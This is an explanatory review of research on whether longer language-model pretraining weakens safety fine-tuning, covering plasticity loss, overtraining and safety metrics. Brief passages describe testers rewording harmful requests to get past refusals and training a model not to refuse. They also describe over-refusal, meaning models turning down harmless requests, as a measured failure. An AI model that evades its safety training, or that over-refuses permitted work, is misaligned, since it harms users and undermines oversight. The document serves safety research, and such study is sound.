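# Does Longer Pretraining Make Safety Fine-Tuning Shallower or More Brittle?

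## What do extended pretraining, shallow and brittle mean?

Developers train large language models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, code, academic papers and other writing. In the second, post-training, the developer turns that text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and to behave as intended. It uses a tiny fraction of the data that pretraining does.

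Developers have made pretraining much longer in recent years. Some researchers have found that models with very long pretraining respond worse to later training. Others have found that safety fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only superficially and is easily undone. Together, these findings raise the worry that each extra trillion words of pretraining might make safety fine-tuning less effective. Testing this requires clear definitions of "longer", "shallow" and "brittle", because people use all three words loosely.

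### How developers make a chat model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Researchers track progress with the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 4.

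Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes the other methods of AI development as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Many developers then add a stage called midtraining. The model still predicts the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset with extra mathematics, code and long documents. The distinction between pretraining and midtraining is partly a matter of naming. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts a reasoning stage and a long-document stage as part of pretraining, while other developers would call both midtraining.

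Post-training usually has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example requests with good replies and trains it to produce such replies. For safety, some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse. It makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, and so teaches distinctions that single examples convey poorly.
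- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own replies, scores them, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from another model that grades the reply.

Safety material can enter at any of these steps. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that models learn helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in the RL stage, along with how to solve science problems and write code.

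The Allen Institute for AI has given the clearest public view of the whole sequence by releasing the data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of its Olmo 3 models, along with the final models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion from long documents, depending on model size. SFT, DPO and RL followed. The larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for the stages through long-document training and 9 for post-training. Much of the post-training time went to evaluation and to repeated runs with different settings, because theory offers little guidance on which settings to pick.

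Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately included instructions with replies, and written-out chains of reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training. A "base" model, the usual name for a model before post-training, may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. According to *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Bilibili isolated the effect of this text by training two 1.9-billion-parameter versions of its model on the same schedule, with all instruction-related data removed from the pretraining text of one. Without such a control, a researcher who compares an early checkpoint with a late one may be comparing different kinds of training data as well as different lengths of training, particularly if the instruction data arrived near the end.

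Released checkpoints make the question testable. A researcher can take copies of one model saved after, say, two and three trillion tokens of pretraining, give both the same post-training, and compare the results.

### Tokens per parameter

Whether a pretraining run is long depends on the size of the model, because a trillion tokens is a lot for a small model but little for a very large one. Length is therefore usually measured in pretraining tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text, and found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. A model trained on more than this is called overtrained. The extra tokens still lower its loss, but a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same computation.

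Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, use two Meta models to show how far practice has moved from that ratio. Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. That is 257 tokens per parameter, about 13 times the 2022 estimate. Its successor, Llama-3-8B, is only slightly larger, at 8 billion parameters, but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, about 94 times the estimate.

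Reports from 2025 and 2026 give pretraining budgets, some in the same range and some above it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model from Hugging Face, was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later stages. When a developer splits pretraining into stages, the table counts only the first.

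| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 257 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,474 | 74 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 847 | 42 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 | 9 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 8 trillion | 2,667 | 133 |
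| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | over 30 trillion | over 3,750 | over 187 |

Small models exceed the estimate by the most, because developers tend to train every model in a family on about the same amount of text. All Qwen3 models were trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in the first stage and about 5 trillion in the second. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on more than 50,000 tokens per parameter in the first stage alone.

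The ratio of training tokens to parameters is ambiguous for the newest large models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral previewed a model in October 2026 with one trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active. Twenty tokens per parameter would mean 20 trillion tokens if all parameters are counted, but just under one trillion if only active ones are. Comparisons of overtraining are safest within one family of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

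Developers overtrain small models for two reasons, even though a larger model would learn more from the same computation. Springer and colleagues attribute the trend to steady gains in zero-shot performance, meaning performance on tasks for which the model gets no worked examples. The other reason is that a smaller model takes less computation to run. By a common approximation, training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, and each token that the finished model writes takes about 2*N*. Training Llama-3-8B therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. By the 2022 estimate, that model would have had a lower loss, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much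 computation for every token it wrote and would not have fitted on a single ordinary graphics card. For a developer who expects millions of users, the computation saved on replies can outweigh the extra training.

Training budgets are not rising in every respect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed in a December 2026 statement that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance marks. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. The figure covers post-training as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply in the same thread pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

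We can infer little about overtraining from the Anthropic figure, though, because a count of operations fixes the product of parameters and tokens but not their ratio. Llama-3-8B used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, yet it was trained on 94 times as many tokens as the 2022 estimate for a model of its size. Kaplan's data do show that capability no longer grows only in pretraining. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan uses them to illustrate how far RL can improve a model whose pretraining performance stays the same. A frontier model of 2026 may therefore differ from its predecessors more in its post-training than in its token count, which limits how far results from small models with long pretraining and brief fine-tuning apply to it.

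### Depth and durability

People who call safety training "shallow" often mean both that it changed the model little and that the change does not last. These are different claims, so it helps to have a word for each.

Depth is how much of a model's output and internal computation safety training has changed. Researchers measure it by comparing the model before and after safety training. They can check how far into a reply the two versions still assign different probabilities to the next token. They can also check which weights changed, and whether the two versions process a harmful request differently in many layers or only a few.

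Durability is how much of a trained behaviour survives later changes to the model, and "brittle" means low durability. Measuring it requires a third model, produced by changing the safety-trained model again. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of harmful requests, safety training raises this to 90%, and later training on mathematics lowers it to 50%. Refusal erosion, the fall in the refusal rate from one training stage to the next, is 40 percentage points. Safety training had added 80 points, so half of its effect survived. Subtracting the base model's rate matters because a model pretrained on more web text may also have been trained on more refusals, and so might start from a different rate.

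A claim that safety training is brittle is incomplete unless it specifies which change to the model undoes the trained behaviour. A behaviour may survive benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data for an ordinary purpose, but disappear when an engineer rounds the weights to save memory or when someone deliberately trains the model not to refuse.

A model's safety training can have either property without the other. Suppose it changed only the first few words of a reply, so that the model begins "I can't help with that" where the base model would have begun "Sure, here is", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. This change is shallow, but if the owner later trains the model only on tables of chemical data, that training may not affect the opening words, and the refusals could last through many rounds. Now suppose safety training reshaped whole replies and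 shifted activity in most of the model's layers. This change is deep, but if the weights that carry it are the same ones a later task needs, even a modest amount of new training might overwrite them, which would make the change brittle.

Both cases are invented, and there is a reasonable intuition on the other side that a small change should be easy to undo. But that is a hypothesis about how depth and durability are related, and it needs its own evidence. The two have to be measured separately, depth by testing, for example, whether only the first few tokens changed, and durability by testing whether refusals vanish after a little fine-tuning.

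### Three ways for safety training to fail

Suppose a developer saves two checkpoints of the same model, one after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and one after 10 trillion, and fine-tunes each on the same 5,000 safety examples. Longer pretraining could do harm in three separate ways.

*The model cannot learn to refuse.* After the 5,000 examples, the early checkpoint refuses 95% of new harmful requests and the late one refuses 60%. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new data within a fixed training budget. The fixed budget matters because the late checkpoint might also reach 95% with 50,000 examples.

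*The model learns to refuse but loses other abilities.* This time both checkpoints refuse 95% of harmful requests, so the training looks successful if only refusals are measured. But the early checkpoint's score on a mathematics test falls from 60 to 58, while the late one's falls from 70 to 50. Losing earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new is called catastrophic forgetting.

*The model learns to refuse and later refuses less.* After safety training, the early and late checkpoints both refuse 95% of harmful requests and have kept their mathematical ability. A customer then trains both to summarise invoices. Afterwards the early checkpoint refuses 90% of harmful requests and the late one refuses 55%, so the late checkpoint's safety training has low durability.

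Loss of refusals is also a kind of forgetting, but it differs from catastrophic forgetting during safety training. In the mathematics example, safety training overwrites what the model learned earlier, while in the invoice example a later change overwrites the safety training. The same mechanism might cause both, so evidence of one is some reason to suspect the other. Direct evidence that refusals are lost requires measuring them after a later change.

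Springer and colleagues point out that keeping weight changes small during fine-tuning protects old abilities but can limit how well the model learns the new task. A cautious developer might therefore replace forgetting with a failure to learn, without making the model any easier to train. For this reason, scores for the new task and for old abilities should be read together. Springer and colleagues report both, using ten general benchmarks for the old abilities. They use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases in which more pretraining makes a model worse after a modification such as fine-tuning. Neither score measures whether a refusal would survive further training.

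### How researchers measure safety

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Testers draw the requests from public collections such as SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 risk categories, and the BeaverTails evaluation set, which has 700 in 14 categories.

A second measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, often after a tester has reworded them to get past the refusals. A lower rate is safer. Some replies are neither refusals nor harmful, and testers differ on whether to count them as successful attacks, so two papers can report very different rates for the same behaviour. If a model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 70, gives dangerous help on 10 and produces vague or garbled text for 20, its refusal rate is 70%. Its attack success rate is 10% if the tester counts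 only harmful answers and 30% if the tester counts everything that is not a refusal.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. It needs to be measured because a model that refuses everything would score well on the other measures. XSTest tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones (a question about how to kill weeds would be an example) and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In an experiment on pretraining length, a late checkpoint may refuse more harmful requests than an early one because it is better at telling them from harmless ones, or because it has become quicker to refuse in general. Measuring over-refusal helps distinguish between these explanations.

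Researchers also need a way to decide whether a reply is a refusal. The simplest method is to search the text for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method counts a reply as a refusal if it begins "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" and then gives the dangerous instructions, and it mistakes a refusal for compliance if the model declines without a stock phrase or steers the user towards a helpline. These errors are worst when fine-tuning is involved, because new training readily changes a model's usual phrasing. If a model trained on terse customer-service replies stops apologising, a keyword search will record a collapse in safety even if the model still gives no dangerous help.

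Many researchers therefore use another language model to judge the replies, which introduces its own errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, then tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe requests. Two of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word, and some of the models trained on them also answered unsafe requests with a single character. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, labelled many of these replies unsafe even though they could not help anyone do harm, so a loss of ability was counted as a loss of safety. For one of the models, the replies were rated more harmful on average as they became less coherent.

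Even when the replies made sense, the results depended on how safety was measured. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset and found that Llama Guard's verdicts on harm did not agree well with a second judge's verdicts on whether the model had refused. The results also depended on when safety was measured. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the fine-tuning data and then fell. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average. The safety training would therefore have looked brittle after one pass but might have looked fairly durable after five. The study used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so it doesn't show whether the later recovery came with more refusals of harmless requests.

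Longer pretraining could lead researchers to mistake lost ability for lost safety. If it makes a model easier to damage, fine-tuning will leave the late checkpoint with more garbled replies than the early one, and an automatic judge may score those replies as harmful. Forgetting would then look like brittle safety training. An experiment can rule this out by reporting the coherence of the replies and the model's general abilities alongside its refusals at every checkpoint.

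## Do networks lose the ability to learn after long training?

Researchers have known since about 2000 that a neural network can get worse at learning new things the longer it trains, a problem called loss of plasticity. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that classify images or control simulated robots, often trained on a long series of different tasks. Language models are much larger, and developers usually mix their pretraining data together from the start, so it was unclear for a long time whether ordinary language models lose plasticity too. The most direct evidence that they do dates from June 2026.

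### Early evidence from images and robots

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, compared two ways of training an image classifier. One network started from random weights and trained on a whole collection of labelled photographs. The other, given a "warm start", trained on half of the photographs first and then on all of them. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the warm-started network was less accurate on new ones. For an 18-layer network on the CIFAR-10 collection, the warm start lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 51.7% with one common optimiser and from 78.0% to 74.4% with another. Even a few passes through the first half were enough to reduce accuracy. Some training settings closed the gap, but with those settings the warm start saved no training time.

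The warm-started network could still learn its training data, but it generalized less well to new cases. The equivalent in safety training would be a model that refuses the harmful requests in its training set but complies with new ones.

*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly networks learn. Lyle and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small networks on a simple game that rewards a network for naming the class of an image. In this kind of learning, the training targets keep changing because they depend partly on the network's own earlier predictions. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers copied the network and gave the copy 2,000 steps to fit a new, random function. Copies from later in training learned more slowly, though they did not get stuck at a high loss. Wider networks lost less of their ability to learn, but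 even a network that filled a graphics card's memory lost some.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found a much larger effect by training for longer. They trained networks to tell apart two of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photograph collection, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. The pairs do not get harder over time, so falling accuracy means the networks are losing their ability to learn. The networks labelled up to 88% of test images correctly on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

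In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on the 100 classes of another image collection, adding five classes at a time while still training on the old ones. The network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images up to 40 classes, but 5% less accurate by 100 classes. They also used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor and the task never changed.

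Dohare and colleagues caution that a network may not lose any plasticity over a small number of tasks. A chat model goes through only a few training stages, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about what happens between pretraining and safety training.

Networks also lose more of their ability to learn when the task changes abruptly. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for images, then repeatedly replaced some of the labels. Replacing all the labels at once severely damaged the networks' ability to learn, while replacing 1% at a time did very little damage, even when the total number of replacements was the same. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, got a similar result by blending each task into the next. They argue that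 after a small change the best weights are close to the old ones, so training can reach them, whereas an abrupt change can leave the network with poor weights that are hard to improve. If abrupt changes were the whole cause, pretraining on a well-mixed collection of text should do little harm.

### Why networks lose plasticity

Researchers have proposed three main causes, and Dohare and colleagues observed all of them in networks that had stopped learning well:

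- *Dormant units.* A unit is one of the small calculators that make up a layer. If its output stays near zero whatever the input, it contributes almost nothing, and training may barely change the weights that feed it.
- *Growing weights.* Weights tend to get larger over training. In networks that rescale the signals between layers, as language models do, a training step of fixed size then has less effect.
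- *Loss of feature rank.* Rank counts the independent patterns in the units' outputs. When many units respond in the same way, the network has fewer distinct features from which to build something new.

No proposed explanation, whether large weights, feature rank or inactive units, accounts for every case. Lyle and colleagues tested all three in 2023 by training 128 game-playing networks under varied conditions. If large weights caused the loss, networks with larger weights should have been less plastic throughout. They were with one set of images, but with another they tended to be slightly more plastic. Feature rank and inactive units were also inconsistently related to plasticity. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also found that no earlier explanation covered all the problems it examined.

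Networks may lose the ability to learn for several independent reasons. Lyle and colleagues argued this in 2024, after finding that fixing one cause did not stop the others from doing damage, while combining remedies prevented nearly all the loss of learning ability on their artificial tasks. They also identified a less obvious fault, in which a unit stays active but its output becomes a linear function of its input, leaving the network less able to represent complicated patterns.

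Other explanations concern the shape of the loss around the current weights. To learn a new task, a network needs directions in which a small change to the weights reliably lowers the loss on that task. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that many of these directions disappear before a network fails to learn. Their disappearance may be closer to a common cause, but it doesn't explain why training leads the weights to a region with so few of them. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that earlier work often describes symptoms without explaining why training fails to recover.

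Researchers disagree less about the remedies than about the causes. Ash and Adams shrank the old weights and added a little random noise before the second round of training, which closed most of the gap. Dohare and colleagues kept networks able to learn over thousands of tasks by continually resetting a few of the least-used units. Keeping weights small often helps too, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports a benefit from doing so during pretraining.

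### Signs of the effect in language models

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) further trained checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, on medical abstracts. They mixed in 130 paragraphs about invented people and things, repeating each paragraph ten times, and then tested how well the models had learned the invented facts. Late checkpoints learned them less well than early ones and showed more catastrophic forgetting on six general benchmarks. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining had the best final scores on both the invented facts and the benchmarks.

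Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to activity inside the model becoming narrower. As pretraining went on, each layer relied on a smaller share of its units, so new facts may have had to overwrite weights already in use. When they boosted the less active half of the units in the final checkpoint, it learned more and forgot less. The boosted checkpoint still did worse than one from halfway through pretraining with similarly broad activity, so narrowing is at most part of the cause. The final checkpoints had also reached the end of their learning-rate schedule, which may have affected them regardless of the number of training tokens.

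Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found a milder effect. They pretrained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then continued on code or mathematics, in more than 450 runs. Let D₁ be the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. The final loss L on the new material closely followed the formula

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

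where A, E and the three αs are positive constants. More first-stage tokens have two opposing effects. They lower the loss at the start of the second stage, which is a head start, but they also make the loss fall more slowly as second-stage tokens accumulate.

The formula implies that extra first-stage tokens still lower the final loss as long as log D₂ is less than α₁/α₃. A model with less pretraining should therefore overtake one with more only when the second stage is very long. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in models that they enlarged between the two stages. The results for a small model trained to about 2,000 tokens per parameter were too noisy to show whether it occurs, and a larger model showed no crossover.

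### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models long enough to find a point at which more pretraining made new learning worse. They used GPT-style models in eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle. Some runs lasted 48 cycles, or 1.92 trillion tokens.

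After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy so that the main model never learned from the test. They chose Vietnamese because it was not in the cycle and belongs to a different language family, so it shares little with the other languages and gives a fairly clean measure of new learning.

They scored each test by the area under the loss curve over training steps. A small area means the loss on Vietnamese fell early. The score depends on both the starting loss and how fast it falls, so a model can do well because the other languages gave it a head start. The learning rate stayed constant outside short warm-up periods. The optimiser keeps running averages from recent steps, and the researchers reset it at the start of every task, so leftover averages cannot explain the results.

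Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 5M and 12M models started getting worse after the first cycle, but the 83M model only after the seventh. Larger models also improved more before getting worse, with the area falling by 0.5% in the 53M model and by more than 1.5% in the 314M model.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the three smallest models with all eight languages mixed together throughout training, which is much closer to ordinary pretraining. All three models again eventually learned Vietnamese less well, so abrupt switches between languages cannot be the only cause. Mixing the languages delayed the decline in at least one model. It took 475 billion tokens for the 27M model to do worse than on its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages were switched abruptly.

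The usual explanations also did not account for these results. In the 106M model, the average size of the weights fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model went dormant, yet the 12M model, which lost a great deal of plasticity, showed no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads, the parts that pick out relevant earlier tokens, came to focus on almost nothing or on almost everything, but these changes did not consistently follow the decline in learning either.

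### How the onset depends on size

To locate the start of the decline more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added tests within the cycles, smoothed the scores and took the lowest point of each curve. They then fitted a power law to the eight results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of non-embedding parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. For a model with 1 billion parameters, T is about 360, and 360 × 5 billion is 1.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 9 trillion tokens at 7 billion parameters and 60 trillion at 70 billion.

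| Non-embedding parameters | Tokens at onset | Tokens per parameter | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30 billion | 6,100 | measured |
| 12 million | 30 billion | 2,500 | measured |
| 27 million | 80 billion | 2,900 | measured |
| 39 million | 90 billion | 2,300 | measured |
| 53 million | 270 billion | 5,000 | measured |
| 83 million | 270 billion | 3,200 | measured |
| 106 million | 310 billion | 2,900 | measured |
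| 314 million | 590 billion | 1,900 | measured |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 | fitted law |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 | fitted law |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 | fitted law |

Under the law, larger models can train on more tokens before they decline, but on fewer tokens per parameter. The number of tokens per parameter at which decline begins is proportional to P^(−0.1731), so it falls by about a third for every tenfold increase in size. A developer who kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed while building ever larger models would eventually reach the onset.

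Small models reach the onset first because they are trained on about as much text as the larger models in their family. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the law predicts onset at about 10 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B (15 trillion) and Qwen3-8B (over 30 trillion) were both trained on more than that. For 32 billion parameters, the predicted onset is about 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times what Olmo 3 32B received in its first stage.

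These comparisons extrapolate the law far beyond the model sizes tested. A 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and a 70-billion-parameter model is more than 220 times as large. The measured values in the table are also scattered, with no steady fall in tokens per parameter between 12 million and 106 million parameters. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, which puts it less than two standard errors from 1, the value at which the onset would be proportional to model size.

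Other curves fit the same eight points tolerably well but give very different estimates for large models. A straight line fits almost as closely as the power law and puts the onset for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 126 trillion tokens. A curve in which each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed number of tasks puts it at 1.2 trillion. The power law did best when the researchers predicted each point from the other seven, but with so few points that is only a weak reason to prefer it. Its estimate for a 1-billion-parameter model is more credible, because that is only about three times the largest size tested, and Springer and colleagues saw fine-tuning get worse in a model with roughly 1 billion parameters after a similar amount of pretraining.

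The effects were also small. In many models, the area under the curve changed by a few per cent or less over the whole run. The last language before the test could matter as much. For example, the 12M model's score was about 2% worse after Japanese than after English. The researchers therefore based their onset estimates only on tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which affected Vietnamese about equally.

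Onset marks the point at which the model learned Vietnamese best, and decline from there may be slow. The 27M model reached its best score after 80 billion tokens and didn't fall back to its score after the first cycle until 320 billion. A model somewhat past its onset may therefore still learn new material better than it did early in pretraining.

### What this means for safety training

Teaching a model to refuse takes far less data than teaching it a new language. The Vietnamese test gave the model 5 billion tokens to learn thousands of words, their spelling and how they combine. Liew and Kato put instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, at millions of tokens or fewer. A set of 5,000 safety examples averaging 200 tokens each would total a million tokens, one five-thousandth of the number in the Vietnamese test.

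The model also starts much closer to the goal, because by the end of pretraining it can already write "I can't help with that" and can often recognise that a request concerns a weapon or a poison. Safety training mostly has to connect the two. Longer pretraining may even make this easier, if it helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Slower learning of Vietnamese therefore does not show that refusal is hard to learn. Liew and Kato's formula also suggests that longer pretraining need not be a handicap, because the head start it gives outweighs the slower progress when the second stage is short. But they fitted the formula to code and mathematics, and refusals may behave differently.

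Loss of plasticity could matter more in long reinforcement learning runs. These require more new learning than training on a few thousand refusals, and the training data change as the model's behaviour changes, as they did for Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant. The Vietnamese experiment did not include this kind of training, but a researcher could adapt its design to safety by training each checkpoint on a fixed set of safety examples instead of Vietnamese text, then counting how many new harmful requests the model refuses.

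## Are models pretrained on more tokens harder to fine-tune?

Long pretraining could make a model harder to fine-tune even if it doesn't slow learning. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that hold the model's existing abilities, and a change of the same size could do more damage to a heavily pretrained model than to a lightly pretrained one. Springer and colleagues (ICML 2025) found this in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. They also found that one public model with 1 billion parameters performed worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion.

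The evidence that models pretrained on more tokens are harder to fine-tune is weaker for larger models. It is strong for the smallest models, but at 1 billion parameters it comes from a few checkpoints. At 7 billion, the researchers did not see the effect over the range they tested.

### Fine-tuning public checkpoints

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints from each of three open models. The table lists the model sizes as 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

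| Model | Pretraining tokens at each checkpoint (trillions) | Tokens per parameter at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | about 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | about 560 |
| LLM360-Amber (7B) | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 | about 190 |

The "2.3 trillion" and "3 trillion" in the paper's main result are the last two OLMo-1B checkpoints, at 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens.

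They trained every checkpoint on three kinds of data:

- Anthropic-HH has about 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The initials stand for "helpful and harmless". Developers usually use it for preference training, but Springer and colleagues used only the preferred replies, as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
- Tülu is a mixture of instruction datasets. They used a random 200,000 of its 490,000 examples.
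- LLaVA teaches a language model to answer questions about images. Training first fits an adapter between a vision model and the language model, then trains the whole model on instructions that come with pictures.

The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may differ between early and late checkpoints. Using a single rate for all of them could make the late checkpoints look bad merely because the rate suited the early ones. For the instruction datasets, the researchers therefore tried seven rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, on each checkpoint and kept whichever gave the best score on the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

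For instruction following, that score came from AlpacaEval, in which a second language model compares two replies to the same instruction and picks the better one. One reply usually comes from GPT-4, but its replies would have been preferred to those of these small models so often that differences between checkpoints would have disappeared. Springer and colleagues instead used a reference model with the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same data. The scores can therefore be used to compare checkpoints of one model, but not different models. For images, they averaged scores on five vision-language benchmarks.

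The base OLMo-1B model improved steadily over pretraining. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also did worse on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. Its scores fell to about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so fine-tuning erased the gains that the base model had made on these tests in the second half of pretraining.

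In the image experiment, by contrast, longer pretraining kept raising the score on image questions, so the late checkpoints learned the new skill at least as well as the earlier ones. But they lost more of their ability on text benchmarks (catastrophic forgetting), and on PIQA the loss was larger than what the extra pretraining had added.

The OLMo-1B result has two weaknesses. First, all the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run, and the score falls between the last two, so the graph would look the same if the final checkpoint were unusual for some reason unrelated to token count. Each score is an average over three fine-tuning runs, but this only reduces the effect of chance in fine-tuning. Second, the checkpoints stopped at different points in the model's learning-rate schedule, so they differ in more than their token counts. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this second problem,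 and Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, raise it as an objection to work on intermediate checkpoints in general. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of the learning rate directly.

### Why the 7-billion-parameter models may have been spared

In an earlier version of their paper, Springer and colleagues reported that OLMo-7B showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, under the same fine-tuning and tests. The published version omits that passage, and its text describes a decline only in OLMo-1B.

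Larger models might not get worse with more pretraining, or OLMo-2-7B and Amber might not have had enough of it. OLMo-1B got worse somewhere beyond 2,350 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 16.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio, more than four times what OLMo-2-7B had at its last checkpoint and more than twelve times what Amber had. The scaling law for plasticity also predicts that a model of this size starts learning more slowly at about 9 trillion tokens, well beyond what either model had.

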